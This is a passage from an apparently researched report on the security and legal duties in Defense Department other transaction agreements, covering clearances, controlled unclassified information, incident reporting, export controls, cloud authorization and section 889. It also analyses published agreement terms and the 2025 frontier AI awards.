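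Foreign investment doesn't automatically disqualify a company. If a foreign shareholder lacks the votes to elect a director and has no right to a board seat, the board may only need to pass a resolution that identifies the shareholder and certifies that the shareholder will have no access to classified information. If the shareholder has a right to a board seat but no effective control, the company usually needs a security control agreement, with at least one cleared US citizen as an outside director.

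When a foreign interest effectively owns or controls the company, the agency may accept a special security agreement. Under that agreement, the owner can have representatives on the board but not a majority, and the company's access to Top Secret and certain other sensitive information generally requires a further finding that the access serves the national interest. Alternatively, the owner can transfer its voting rights to cleared US citizens through a voting trust or proxy agreement, which removes those limits on access.

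Reviews of foreign ownership could matter a lot to AI developers, which raise large sums from investors around the world. A cleared company must report changes in its foreign ownership and tell the security agency when it enters discussions that could reasonably lead to foreign control. The government can suspend or revoke the clearance if the company won't accept suitable protections. But Part 117 requires this review only when a company needs classified access, so it doesn't apply to an unclassified prototype agreement, however large the award.

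### Clearing the staff

A company can give an employee classified information only if the company has determined that the employee needs it, the government has decided the employee can be trusted, and the employee has signed a nondisclosure agreement. Companies must request clearances for only the minimum number of employees necessary and may not build up a "cache" of cleared staff for future work. The government can grant temporary access, normally for no more than a year, while it finishes investigating an employee.

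Noncitizens face a much stricter rule. The security agency may give a noncitizen a limited access authorization if the person has rare and urgently needed skills and no suitable US citizen is readily available. The authorization can't cover Top Secret, intelligence or communications security information, among other categories. An AI company may therefore have to keep a foreign national off the classified part of a project, even if that person is its best researcher on the problem, and the OT agreement can't change that.

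### Unclassified information that the government controls

By contrast, eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), the text of 32 CFR part 2002, binds executive agencies directly but reaches companies only "through incorporation into agreements". It defines an agreement as any vehicle that sets out CUI handling requirements, which can include an OT agreement, but it imposes nothing on the company until an official puts a CUI term into the agreement.

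Officials have limited room to leave it out. They should have a written agreement "whenever feasible" before they share CUI with a company, and the agreement must include at least these terms:

- The company must handle CUI in accordance with the executive order that created the program, part 2002 and the government's CUI registry.
- Misuse of CUI is subject to the penalties that existing law provides.
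- The company must report any failure to follow the handling rules.

An OT agreement is already a written agreement, so the department could hardly argue that one wasn't feasible. If it shared CUI without these terms, the department would probably be violating part 2002, but the company would not. If an agency can't get an agreement and its mission requires it to share CUI, it need only tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" protection. The recipient faces no obvious penalty for ignoring that request.

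Part 2002 also limits what the parties can negotiate. Agencies must generally use NIST SP 800-171 when they set security requirements for CUI on a company's own systems. An officer therefore shouldn't accept a company's commercial security certification as a complete substitute for that standard, even though the agreement can lawfully omit DFARS 252.204-7012. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limitations on applicability of agency CUI policies* (2016) also bars agencies from adding CUI handling requirements beyond those that the executive order, part 2002 or the registry permits.

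If an OT agreement cites NIST SP 800-171 without specifying a version, the parties could reasonably disagree about which requirements the company has to meet. Part 2002 incorporates the 2015 edition, with updates to January 2016, while DFARS 252.204-7012 now specifies Revision 2.

When the company operates a system on the department's behalf, Part 2002 treats the system as if it belonged to the agency, so the department can apply its own internal security requirements. Even a system with both government and private users can fall into this category. A model that the company hosts to process the department's documents could well do so, but a development server that receives CUI only incidentally while the company builds the product would probably remain under NIST SP 800-171.

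ISOO administers the CUI program for the whole executive branch, and the Defense Department has its own instructions for carrying it out. One of them, DoDI 5200.48, assigns responsibilities for CUI across the department and creates its CUI registry, according to *DoDI Instruction 5200.48*, a page from ND-ISAC, a defense industry information-sharing group.

Another source of these duties is DoDI 8582.01, *Security of Non-DoD Information Systems Processing Unclassified Nonpublic DoD Information* (2019), a Department of Defense instruction that covers more than controlled unclassified information (CUI). According to the trade publication Inside Defense, its purpose is to manage the security of outside systems that hold "unclassified nonpublic DOD information", including CUI. An unpublished test result could therefore come under the instruction even if no law makes it CUI.

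Neither instruction is likely to bind a company by itself. The 2012 edition of the second, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 8582.01*, applied to information held by outsiders only "to the extent provided by the applicable contract, grant, or other legal agreement". The department replaced that edition in 2019, so its wording isn't conclusive. But part 2002 also provides that an agency's CUI policies generally don't apply to outsiders without separate legal authority. An agreements officer should treat the instructions as orders to the government and write the necessary duties into the agreement.

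### A reporting rule that names OT agreements

One regulation for unclassified systems mentions OT agreements. Under 32 CFR part 236 (eCFR, *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities*, 2015), the duty to report cyber incidents "shall be included in all forms of agreements", and the forms listed include "other transaction agreements". The Federal Register (2016) notice of the final rule repeats that scope.

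The requirement applies when a company's unclassified systems hold or transmit covered defense information, or when the company provides operationally critical support. Most of the duties closely match those in DFARS 252.204-7012, including reporting within 72 hours, preserving evidence, giving investigators access and flowing the requirements down to subcontractors.

This considerably narrows the gap that an OT agreement can leave. If an intruder reaches a server holding marked aircraft maintenance data, the company should have to report it to the department within three days, even though its agreement has no DFARS clauses. If the agreement has no such reporting term, the agreements officer left out something the regulation requires.

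The department could reasonably argue that it can still demand the report if the agreement is silent. According to its statement of purpose, part 236 "requires all DoD contractors" to report, and it defines a contractor as anyone who has accepted "any type of agreement or order" to provide research, supplies or services. The rule that lawful agreement terms prevail over part 236 may not help the company, because silence isn't obviously a conflict with the regulation.

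There would be little point in requiring officials to insert the incident-reporting duty if it already applied without them. Lawyers at Inside Government Contracts (2016) told companies with other kinds of agreements to expect new terms on incident reporting, though it was unclear when, so they evidently expected the duty to come through the agreements. Courts do sometimes read a missing mandatory clause into a procurement contract, but it isn't clear that they would do the same for an OT agreement. It would therefore be unwise for a company to assume that the omission frees it from the duty, or for the department to assume that a court would supply the missing clause.

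Another limit of Part 236 is that it deals mostly with what happens after an incident. It doesn't require the company to meet NIST SP 800-171 beforehand, so that requirement has to come from the CUI terms. If an officer inserts only the reporting duty, the company may promptly report a break-in that better security would have prevented.

The Department of Defense has at least made reporting easier. Under a 2024 rule, contractors report through an account in the system they already use for electronic payments, instead of using a special digital certificate that cost about $175 a year. The department changed DoDI 8582.01 to match.

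### Export controls and foreign staff

Export controls bind a company whatever its agreement says. There are two main sets of rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and related technical data. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover many civilian products and technologies with military uses.

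Information can be exported without leaving the country. If an engineer on a work visa opens a controlled technical file in a California office, the company may have exported it to the engineer's home country. Part 117's definitions similarly count giving controlled technical data to foreign persons as a defense service "whether in the United States or abroad".

An AI developer therefore has to check whether export controls cover the data before assigning staff to work with it. Suppose the department supplies technical drawings of a missile to help adapt a model for maintenance crews. If ITAR covers the drawings, a foreign engineer can't use them without a license or an exemption, even if the OT agreement has no rule about foreign staff. The same problem arises if a foreign contractor can read the files while maintaining the company's servers.

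Export rules and clearance rules treat lawful permanent residents differently. A lawful permanent resident isn't a "foreign person" under the export rules and can normally work with export-controlled data, but is a noncitizen under part 117 and can't get an ordinary security clearance. A company that uses a single nationality rule for all its defense work will probably either exclude people unnecessarily or let someone see information they shouldn't.

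DARPA's sample agreement has a separate, negotiable article on foreign access to technology. According to DARPA's course, no statute or policy requires the article. DARPA introduced it because Congress was worried that the benefits of public research money would go overseas. Under the article, which usually lasts about three years, a company generally needs approval before it sells or licenses the technology to a foreign firm. DARPA has received many requests for approval and has granted all but one.

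Moving technology to a company's own foreign subsidiary for work under the agreement doesn't count as a transfer under that article, but it may still be an export that needs a license. The parties can delete the article from an OT agreement, but the export rules still apply.

These rules place strong limits on who may receive certain technology, but they don't replace a cybersecurity clause because they don't impose NIST SP 800-171 or a general 72-hour reporting deadline. They also leave out much of the information the military would want to protect, such as personnel records and many routine logistics plans.

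### Cloud services and Impact Levels

The department's rules for cloud services mainly restrict its own offices. Before an office puts its data in a commercial cloud service, the service generally needs an authorization for the right Impact Level. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) reviews the security evidence and grants a provisional authorization. The office then decides whether to accept the remaining risk for its own system.

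DISA's cloud security guide sets both the levels and the personnel rules that go with them. In broad terms, they are:

| Impact Level | Information | Provider staff with access to the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-risk unclassified information | Staff with a basic background check |
| 4 | CUI | US persons with a background investigation suited to their role |
| 5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems | US persons with a background investigation suited to their role |
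| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | US citizens with a Secret clearance |

"US persons" includes permanent residents, so permanent residents on a developer's staff may be able to support a Level 5 service but not a Level 6 one. Level 6 work also falls under part 117, which requires a company clearance and a foreign ownership review. The companies now moving onto classified networks will face these rules. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the May 2026 deals involve networks at Levels 6 and 7 and describes both as approved for information up to Secret. Level 7 wasn't part of the guide's original scale.

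An OT agreement doesn't authorize a service, and the department still needs an authorization even if the agreement never mentions Impact Levels. A developer can choose not to seek authorization, but then the department shouldn't put its data in the service. The developer can also run its model in a cloud that is already authorized. The cloud provider will then meet many of the requirements, though the developer's own service and staff may still need approval.

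This is a strong safeguard as long as officials follow the process, but it is less rigid than export law because the officials who authorize systems have some discretion to accept risks.

### Does section 889 cover OT agreements?

Section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019 restricts federal dealings involving telecommunications and video equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera. Because Section 889 is a statute, an OT agreement's exemption from the FAR doesn't by itself exempt it from these restrictions. But Congress didn't say whether they cover OT agreements.

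Under the statute, an agency may not "procure or obtain" equipment or services that use the banned equipment as an important component. It also may not "enter into a contract" with a company that uses such equipment, even if that use has nothing to do with the government's work. This second ban is much broader, and a Huawei router in a developer's overseas office could be enough to block a contract unless an exception applied.

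The first ban probably covers prototype agreements. The word "obtain" is broader than "procure", and the department obtains something when a company delivers a prototype. It would also be odd if officials could avoid a ban on risky equipment by choosing a different type of agreement.

It is less clear whether the second ban covers OT agreements. An OT agreement is a contract in the ordinary sense, and there is a good case for reading "contract" broadly because the ban is meant to keep certain equipment away from the government's suppliers. But Congress authorized OT agreements as transactions "other than" contracts, and section 889 has a separate provision for grants and loans, which suggests that Congress named other types of funding when it wanted to cover them.

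The implementing rules don't settle this either. One set is in the FAR, which doesn't govern OT agreements, and another is in the government's rules for grants. DARPA's course groups research agreements with grants and describes them as traditionally subject to the grant rules, so the ban might apply to research agreements through those rules. The course groups prototype agreements, the type used for the AI awards, with procurement contracts. Its list of laws that do and don't apply to OT agreements omits section 889.

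There is no authoritative answer on whether the second ban applies, and no court appears to have decided the question. Even if it does, section 889 restricts the agency. In an ordinary procurement, FAR clauses require the company to check its equipment and disclose what it finds. Without a similar term in an OT agreement, the department would have to obey the ban without the information it needs to do so. The simplest solution is for the agreements officer to write the restriction and a disclosure duty into the agreement, whatever the statute requires.

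### The duties by source

| Work | Source | What triggers it | How it reaches the company | Who administers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | 32 CFR part 117 | Access to classified information | Directly once the company has a clearance, and through the required security clause | DCSA for the Defense Department, with ISOO overseeing policy |
| Classified | 32 CFR part 2004 | An agreement that needs classified access | Officials must insert the security clause and specification | The buying office, with ISOO overseeing policy |
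| Classified | Cloud rules, Level 6 | Secret data in a cloud service | The department needs an authorization before it uses the service | DISA and the office using the service |
| Unclassified | 32 CFR part 2002 | The department shares CUI, or the company creates it for the department | Through terms that officials must insert | ISOO, with the Defense Department responsible for its own agreements |
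| Unclassified | DoDI 8582.01 | Nonpublic department information on an outside system | Probably only through the agreement | The department's chief information officer |
| Unclassified | 32 CFR part 236 | Covered defense information on the company's systems, or operationally critical support | Through a term that officials must insert, and arguably directly | The department's industrial base cybersecurity program and its Cyber Crime Center |
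| Unclassified | Cloud rules, Levels 2 to 5 | Department data in a cloud service | The department needs an authorization before it uses the service | DISA and the office using the service |
| Both | ITAR and EAR | Export of controlled items or technology, including release to a foreign person in the United States | Directly | The State Department for ITAR and the Commerce Department for EAR |
| Both | Section 889 | Banned equipment in what the agency obtains or, if the second ban applies, anywhere in the company's operations | The agency must comply, and needs a term in the agreement to make the company check and disclose | Each agency for its own agreements |

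## What security terms do published OT agreements contain?

Published OT agreements, and the supplier terms that flow down from them, include many of the security terms that the law lets the parties leave out. The most detailed public examples come from DARPA and two defense manufacturers, Textron Systems and GE Aerospace. All of them use NIST SP 800-171 as the security standard for CUI and restrict what a company may publish about sensitive work. They differ much more on how quickly a company must report a break-in, who may work on the project, which cloud rules apply and whether anyone checks the company's security.

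DARPA wrote its own short cybersecurity article. Textron Systems has published one set of terms that copies standard clauses almost word for word, and another that mostly lists them by number. GE Aerospace's terms combine wording very close to DARPA's with a long copy of DFARS 252.204-7012.

### The documents

DARPA's *Other Transaction for Research* is an undated model agreement under section 4021, so it is a less direct guide to the AI awards, which were prototype agreements. But three DARPA models for prototypes also list an article with the same title, "Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting", a title DARPA took from clause 7012. These models are the *SBIR Sample OT for Prototypes* (2023), which is for small businesses, the *Other Transaction Agreement for Prototypes* (2025) and the undated *Other Transaction for Prototypes*.

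The clearest link to a signed agreement is in Textron Systems' *General Terms and Conditions for Purchase Orders* (2026). The April 7 version is for suppliers on LASSO, an Army program for a small loitering munition. Suppliers that publish anything about the work must credit "Other Transaction number W91CRB-26-9-A007", so these terms flow down from an OT agreement.

The other two documents are very probably based on OT agreements, and the evidence for this is good but indirect. Textron Systems' *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated into Agreement* (March 30, 2026) is attached to an agreement involving M240 machine guns. It replaces "contract" with "agreement" and "Contracting Officer" with "Agreement Officer", edits that would make little sense in a procurement contract. GE Aerospace's *Sentry Program* (January 29, 2026) sets terms for suppliers and refers to a prototype and an agreements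 officer.

| Document | Cybersecurity | Personnel | Data handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, research model, undated | NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent measures; report to DARPA within 72 hours; no specific cloud rule; none of this applies to fundamental research | No citizenship or vetting rule in the articles | DARPA approves publications, except for fundamental research; no article on returning or deleting government data |
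| Textron Systems, tailored clauses, March 2026 | NIST SP 800-171; report within 72 hours; FedRAMP Moderate for outside clouds; CMMC in stages | Clearance rules for classified work; control of ID badges; certifications for cybersecurity staff | Approval before release, with requests 10 business days ahead; limits on using some government-furnished information |
| Textron Systems, LASSO supplier terms, April 2026 | Clause 7012 and the assessment clause, by number; no CMMC clause | Clearance, ID badge and work eligibility clauses where they apply | Review 30 days before release; return of confidential information on request; use only for the program |
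| GE Aerospace, Sentry supplier terms, January 2026 | NIST SP 800-171; "rapidly report" with no number of hours; FedRAMP Moderate for outside clouds | US citizens only for CUI; dual citizens need approval | Approval before release, even of the sponsor's identity; marking rules; data available for three years |

### DARPA's short version of clause 7012

Article 10 of DARPA's research model keeps the central duties of 7012. The company must implement NIST SP 800-171 on its systems that hold CUI or controlled technical information, report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and keep images of affected systems for at least 90 days. However, the company reports incidents to DARPA instead of through the department's online portal.

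DARPA also made it easier to depart from the standard. Unlike 7012, Article 10 doesn't require the chief information officer's approval. Implementation "may be tailored to facilitate equivalent safeguarding measures", but the article doesn't name anyone who has to agree that the measures are equivalent. A company with a strong commercial security program would probably welcome this flexibility, but it could cause a dispute after a breach if DARPA only then learns which requirements the company replaced.

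In other ways, Article 10 requires more than 7012. DARPA keeps 7012's definition of a cyber incident, which is limited to computer networks, but adds any suspected loss or compromise of protected information on the company's systems. A lost laptop containing CUI could therefore trigger a report even if no hacker was involved. The company also agrees to "rapidly implement security measures as recommended by DARPA", an open-ended promise that isn't in 7012. An AI developer that runs its commercial models on the same network would want to know how far those recommendations could go.

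Article 10 omits some of the protections that 7012 gives each side. It doesn't require the government to protect proprietary information in incident reports, and it sets no rule for outside cloud providers. Its duties cover "the performer's information systems", which might not include a rented cloud. DARPA defines a broader term, "covered contractor information system", that includes systems others operate for the company, but doesn't use it in any of the duties.

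By default, however, none of Article 10's requirements apply. The article exempts fundamental research, which broadly means research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and DARPA expects work under this model to qualify. If the company later needs to handle covered defense information, the requirements take effect, and both sides are supposed to record the change in a signed modification.

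Suppose an AI lab is studying how well models summarize technical documents, and a military office sends it real maintenance reports marked as CUI. If nobody has modified the agreement, the lab could argue that it has no duties under Article 10 yet. DARPA could reply that the change in the work triggered those duties, and that a modification would only document the change. DARPA's reading seems better, but the lab may not have the security measures in place by then.

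### "Adequate security", copied and changed

Textron Systems' tailored clauses are much closer to the original. They copy the definition of "adequate security" from 7012 unchanged, and most of the edits in the rest of the clause replace one noun with another. Someone evidently used search-and-replace, because "a agreement" appears many times.

| Part of the clause | Standard clause 7012 | Tailored version | What the change does |
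|---|---|---|---|
| Information that the department supplies | Marked or identified in the "contract" | Marked or identified in the "agreement" | Makes the definition fit an OT agreement |
| Edition of NIST SP 800-171 | Revision 2 in the current text | The edition "in effect at the time the solicitation is issued", or another the officer authorizes | Could require Revision 3 |
| Request to use an alternative measure | Goes to the contracting officer, and the chief information officer decides | Goes to the agreements officer, and the chief information officer decides | Changes the recipient but not the decision-maker |
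| Cloud service run for the government | Must follow the cloud clause "of this contract" | Must follow the cloud clause "of this agreement" | Depends on whether the agreement contains that clause |

Replacing "contract" with "agreement" matters because clause 7012 protects only information connected to the contract. If the parties to an OT agreement attached the clause unchanged, the company could argue that there was no contract in the procurement sense, and so no covered defense information. A court might well reject that argument, since the parties presumably meant the clause to have some effect, but the problem is easy to avoid. Textron Systems does so in its LASSO terms with a general rule that "Contract" means the supplier's order.

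More seriously, the tailored clause is unclear about which edition of NIST SP 800-171 applies. Its heading cites a May 2024 deviation in which the department fixed the standard at Revision 2, but its text still has the older wording, which refers to the edition in effect when the department issued the solicitation. NIST also published Revision 3 in May 2024, so for any later solicitation the heading suggests Revision 2 and the text suggests Revision 3.

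The company would have the better case for Revision 2, because another clause in the same attachment describes a perfect assessment score as 110, which matches Revision 2's 110 requirements. The security clause also lets the agreements officer settle the matter by authorizing a different edition in writing. But an engineer who read only the security clause could reasonably build to the wrong standard.

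The reference to the cloud clause would matter most for an AI service. The tailored version refers to DFARS 252.239-7010, but the attachment doesn't include that clause. The parties may have put it elsewhere in the agreement, and a weapons program may not need it. If an AI company hosted a model for the department under the same text, and nobody had added the cloud clause, the agreement would refer to security requirements it didn't contain. The department's own rules on cloud authorization would still apply.

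The GE Aerospace agreement avoids a missing clause by referring directly to the DFARS section on cloud policy, 48 CFR 239.7602. That section mainly sets out what the department must do when it buys cloud services, such as checking that a provider has an authorization, so it is a less natural source of duties for a supplier than the cloud clause.

### What goes missing when drafters combine texts

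The first part of GE Aerospace's security article follows DARPA's wording closely, with "MPO", the program's government office, in place of DARPA. The next part is a rearranged copy of 7012, so a supplier must report an incident to both MPO and the department's portal. The two parts conflict on alternatives to NIST SP 800-171. The first lets a supplier tailor its measures and doesn't name anyone who must approve them, while the second gives the decision to the chief information officer.

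GE Aerospace's terms omit the 72-hour deadline. 7012 and DARPA's article give the number of hours in their definition of "rapidly report", but GE Aerospace uses the phrase without the definition. A supplier could claim that a report made after a week was rapid. The department would have a good answer, because 32 CFR part 236 sets a 72-hour deadline for essentially the same duty, but a supplier working only from GE's terms wouldn't know that.

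GE Aerospace's version also leaves out the paragraph of 7012 that gives the department access to equipment for forensic analysis. It requires suppliers to provide further information on request, but not to let investigators examine a server. Yet a supplier that uses an outside cloud must still make sure the cloud provider gives access to equipment. It isn't clear whether GE Aerospace or the government dropped the paragraph, or whether the omission was deliberate.

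These terms also require suppliers to warrant that, to the best of their knowledge, their software contains no malicious code or other internal component that could damage systems or reveal data the software processes. A supplier that reasonably suspects otherwise must tell the agreements officer immediately. For an AI developer, this would clearly cover a backdoor planted in its software. It probably wouldn't cover a model's ordinary tendency to reveal information when a user tricks it, since the example in the text is a computer virus.

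Some paragraphs are marked "FOUO" ("for official use only"), an old label for sensitive unclassified information. One of them is the instruction to report cyber incidents to the department's website, even though the same instruction is in the public text of 7012. GE Aerospace has put the whole document on its public website. This is a small example of the inconsistent marking that contractors complained about to the CMMC task force.

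### CMMC and other checks

Textron Systems' two documents are eight days apart, but only the tailored clauses include CMMC requirements. Under those clauses, Textron Systems needs a Level 2 self-assessment when the agreement begins and an outside Level 2 assessment within 180 days of the award. It must then reach Level 3 when the agreements officer notifies it. In the LASSO terms, Textron Systems instead lists DFARS 252.204-7020, the older number of the clause that lets the government assess a company's security.

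Negotiation can produce terms like the staged approach, which, unlike the standard CMMC clause, lets a company start work before it completes the outside assessment. This makes it easier to bring in a firm that is new to defense work. In return, the agreements officer can require a higher level during the project. The risk is that the company handles CUI for up to six months before anyone outside it has checked its security.

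The July 2026 suspension of CMMC's outside assessments fell within those 180 days if the award came around the date of the document. But the suspension changed the procurement rules, and an OT agreement that states the requirement in its own text would probably keep it until the parties signed a modification. Copying a standard clause into an agreement can preserve a duty that the department has suspended everywhere else, or an outdated edition of a standard.

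Neither DARPA's Article 10 nor GE Aerospace's terms include a CMMC requirement or give the government a general right to assess the company's cybersecurity. DARPA can audit financial records for up to three years after its research agreements end, but those records wouldn't show whether the company encrypts its files. Under these two documents, the government would rely mainly on the company's assurances about its security until an incident occurred.

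### Who may work on the project

GE Aerospace has by far the strictest personnel rule. Only US citizens may handle the program's CUI, and dual citizens need the customer's approval before working on the program at all. The company attributes the CUI rule to the program's operations security requirements. Suppliers must also have a controlled area for building and testing, controlled shipping for certain parts, and insider threat management.

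This citizens-only rule is much stricter than the export rules and the department's rules for unclassified cloud services, which both admit permanent residents. Because 32 CFR part 2002 limits extra CUI handling rules, a company could ask what authority the department has for the restriction, but a supplier that wants the work will probably comply. The rule could exclude a large share of an AI developer's research staff from an unclassified project.

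GE Aerospace also misdefines "US person" for export purposes. Its definition includes anyone who meets the "substantial presence test", a tax rule based on days spent in the country. An engineer on a temporary visa can meet that test and still be a foreign person under the export rules. The mistake is harmless in this program because only citizens qualify, but it would be dangerous if another company copied the definition into an agreement that admitted all US persons.

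The personnel terms in Textron Systems' tailored clauses depend more on what each person does. Staff with access to classified information are subject to the usual clearance rules. Employees with government ID badges must return the badges when they no longer need them or leave the company, and the agreements officer may delay the final payment if the company doesn't comply. People who do cybersecurity work on the department's systems need approved professional certifications, or they lose access.

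The LASSO terms include the clauses on clearances and badges where they apply. Textron Systems also lists a clause on verifying that employees may legally work in the United States, and one on drug-free workplaces for projects that involve classified access, but neither is a background check. For unclassified work, the main vetting requirement in all these documents comes indirectly, from the screening rule in NIST SP 800-171. Under DARPA's research model, that requirement does not apply while the work counts as fundamental research.

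### Foreign buyers and partners

DARPA and GE Aerospace also restrict foreign access to the technology itself. Under DARPA's model research agreement, a company must give at least 60 days' notice before it transfers technology developed under the agreement to a foreign firm. DARPA is supposed to answer within 30 days. A sale of the company counts as a transfer, so a foreign takeover could need DARPA's consent. If the company makes a transfer without approval, it must refund what DARPA paid to develop the technology and give the government a broad license to use it.

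GE Aerospace's suppliers have much less freedom. The government agency has an "absolute right to deny" them even discussions with a foreign entity about the prototype or product, during the agreement and for five years afterward. This may be reasonable for specialized military hardware, but an AI developer that sells essentially the same model to the military and to European customers could hardly accept it unless "product" were defined narrowly. DARPA's version would be easier to accept because it covers only technology developed under the agreement, which might mean a military adaptation but not the underlying commercial model.

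### Publishing results

All the documents require some form of publication review, although DARPA exempts fundamental research. Textron Systems' tailored clauses keep the standard approval rule almost unchanged, but the company's LASSO suppliers have to submit material 30 days ahead instead of 10 business days. They also can't discuss or display the weapon at a conference without the consent of both Textron Systems and the government.

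GE Aerospace goes further and bars suppliers from revealing, without written approval, who is sponsoring the agreement or why the government is interested. An AI company under the same term couldn't announce that it had won the work without that approval.

For research that isn't fundamental, DARPA offers alternative wording that requires a company to get approval before publishing information from the project. But the part of the article on submitting material for review excludes releases related to open sourcing or the sale of products. The article's opening paragraph still prohibits releasing information developed under the agreement without approval, so an AI developer would have only a weak argument that it could publish a model's weights without review as a form of open sourcing. An AI agreement based on this text should address model weights explicitly.

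### Keeping, returning and reusing data

The LASSO terms have the clearest limits on what a company may do with data. A supplier may use confidential information from Textron Systems or the government only for the program and any licenses it has received. It must return all copies on request, including digital ones, and the duty of confidentiality continues after the agreement ends. These protections normally apply only if the information carries a written label or the party that disclosed it identifies it as confidential within 30 days.

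These terms would probably stop a supplier from using labeled government files to train a commercial AI model, since that isn't part of the program. But Textron Systems clearly wrote them for people and documents. They let employees reuse information in their "unaided memories" without liability. If a supplier trains a model on a set of files and then returns them, the model may still be able to reproduce some of the contents. It is unclear whether the model would then count as a copy that the supplier must return.

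GE Aerospace's terms focus more on keeping data available. For three years after the agreement ends, its suppliers must give the program office access, on request, to any data they generated but didn't deliver. They must also label unclassified technical documents with the correct distribution restrictions and mark certain deliverables as not releasable to the Defense Technical Information Center, the department's research library. None of these terms requires a supplier to delete government data when the work ends.

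### How the documents handle section 889

These documents also offer evidence on an open question, whether section 889's ban on entering into a "contract" with a company that uses Huawei or certain other Chinese equipment covers OT agreements. In summarizing the ban, Textron Systems writes "agreement" and GE Aerospace writes "contract/agreement". Whoever drafted the terms evidently thought the ban applied, or wanted to act as if it did. Both documents require a company that finds the equipment during the work to report it within one business day, which gives the department information it wouldn't get under the statute alone.

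DARPA's model research agreement instead cites section 889's separate provision on grants and loans, and prohibits the company from spending the agreement's money on the banned equipment. A company with a Huawei router in an overseas office could comply as long as it hadn't bought the router with DARPA's money. This fits DARPA's general practice of treating research agreements like grants. Neither DARPA's model nor private drafting choices settle what the law requires for a prototype agreement.

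### How typical are these terms?

The sample is small and probably makes OT agreements look more protective than they are. Textron Systems and GE Aerospace are established defense manufacturers whose staff and systems already meet the standard clauses, so accepting them takes relatively little extra work. They publish supplier terms because thousands of smaller firms need to read them. A commercial technology company that persuaded the government to drop a clause has no similar reason to publish the result.

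Supplier terms are also imperfect evidence of what the government negotiated. Textron Systems' *General Terms and Conditions for Purchase Orders* (2026) has a general version, dated April 27, with the same form number and opening text as the LASSO version. Much of the LASSO list may therefore come from the company's usual form. Under the LASSO terms, if a listed clause differs in substance from the one in Textron Systems' agreement with the government, the clause in that agreement applies. The form may include protections the Army never asked for, or omit changes it did ask for.

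None of the documents comes from CDAO, which made the AI awards, or from the Defense Innovation Unit, which specializes in buying commercial technology. They also include no base agreements from the consortia, the groups of companies through which the department places many prototype projects. These organizations often deal with firms that have little defense experience, so their security terms could be less demanding than Textron Systems' or better suited to cloud software. The agreements with the frontier AI companies would be the most relevant ones to compare.

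DARPA's model agreements are evidence of what one experienced agency asks for first, but a company may sign different terms. In its *OTA Model Agreement and Instructions*, archived in 2004, DARPA told bidders that it was "willing to negotiate all terms and conditions". Under its newer research and prototype models, companies may suggest edits, but they must explain any that aren't administrative, and DARPA may reject them. DARPA still says the final terms will vary with each award.

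Some small projects may involve no negotiation. In one biological technologies program, DARPA offered companies a faster award of up to $2 million if they accepted its prescribed terms in advance. A company negotiating a $200 million agreement has far more reason to spend time on the wording, and probably more influence over it.

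## What do the agreements with frontier AI companies say about security?

Parts of the Defense Department's agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI are now public. They contain much more about the work and the permitted uses of the models than about cybersecurity. But they show what sensitive information the companies can receive and where some of their engineers may work, which gives a fair idea of the security terms the agreements need.

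### The four awards of 2025

OpenAI got the first agreement in June 2025, a month before CDAO announced all four companies together. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal awards, has an entry for each agreement: *HQ08832590012* for OpenAI, *HQ08832590013* for Google, *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic and *HQ08832590015* for a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. The last is almost certainly the xAI award, since xAI is the only one of the four companies without an entry under its own name.

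| Company | Agreement number | Start | End | Ceiling | Amount HigherGov lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | June 16, 2025 | June 15, 2027 | $200 million | $1,999,999 |
| Google | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | July 2025 | July 2027 | $200 million | $1,999,998 |
| Anthropic | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | July 15, 2025 | July 14, 2027 | $200 million | $1,999,998 |
| xAI (as AIQ Phase LLC) | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | July 2025 | July 2027 | $200 million | $1,999,998 |

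The last two columns differ by a factor of 100. When the department signed with OpenAI and Anthropic, it legally committed just under $2 million to each. By March 31, 2026, the date of the last update to the OpenAI entry, OpenAI's amount had grown by one dollar, although the company had agreed a month earlier to put its models on classified networks. The department may be paying for that work some other way, or the entry may be incomplete.

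In its award notices, the department expected OpenAI and Anthropic to finish in July 2026. It later extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, while Anthropic described its own as a two-year agreement from the start.

CDAO's announcement didn't specify which of section 4022's four conditions the department relied on, but HigherGov's entries for both OpenAI and Anthropic record significant participation by a nontraditional contractor and no funding from outside the government. So the department apparently used the first condition, and neither company had to share the cost.

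Both awards also count as competed, which makes it easier to move to production without a new competition. An OpenAI spokesperson said the project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects*.

The department may have other OT agreements with the same companies besides these four. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million agreement for "AI platform training" with the military's cyberwarfare command. HigherGov lists it as a one-year prototype agreement from October 2025. Hardly anyone had written about it, though it was worth more than the department had obligated under OpenAI's much better-known award.

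Poulson blames the disclosure rules for some of this. OT agreements don't appear on USAspending.gov, a public website for federal spending, because they fall outside the FAR. In late February 2026 the government also began redirecting visitors from the older procurement database to a site where they need an account to see such records. Even a complete entry lists only dates, amounts and a few codes, not security terms.

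### How the documents became public

The best source on the agreements' contents is a set of more than 400 pages of federal records. The news outlet The Intercept obtained them through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and described them on September 8, 2026, in two articles, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* and *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

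The released pages cover the original four agreements and some later amendments. Many are heavily redacted. For example, the department added deliverables as the projects grew, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Only one of the released documents, OpenAI's, concerns deployment on classified networks. The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents when it published.

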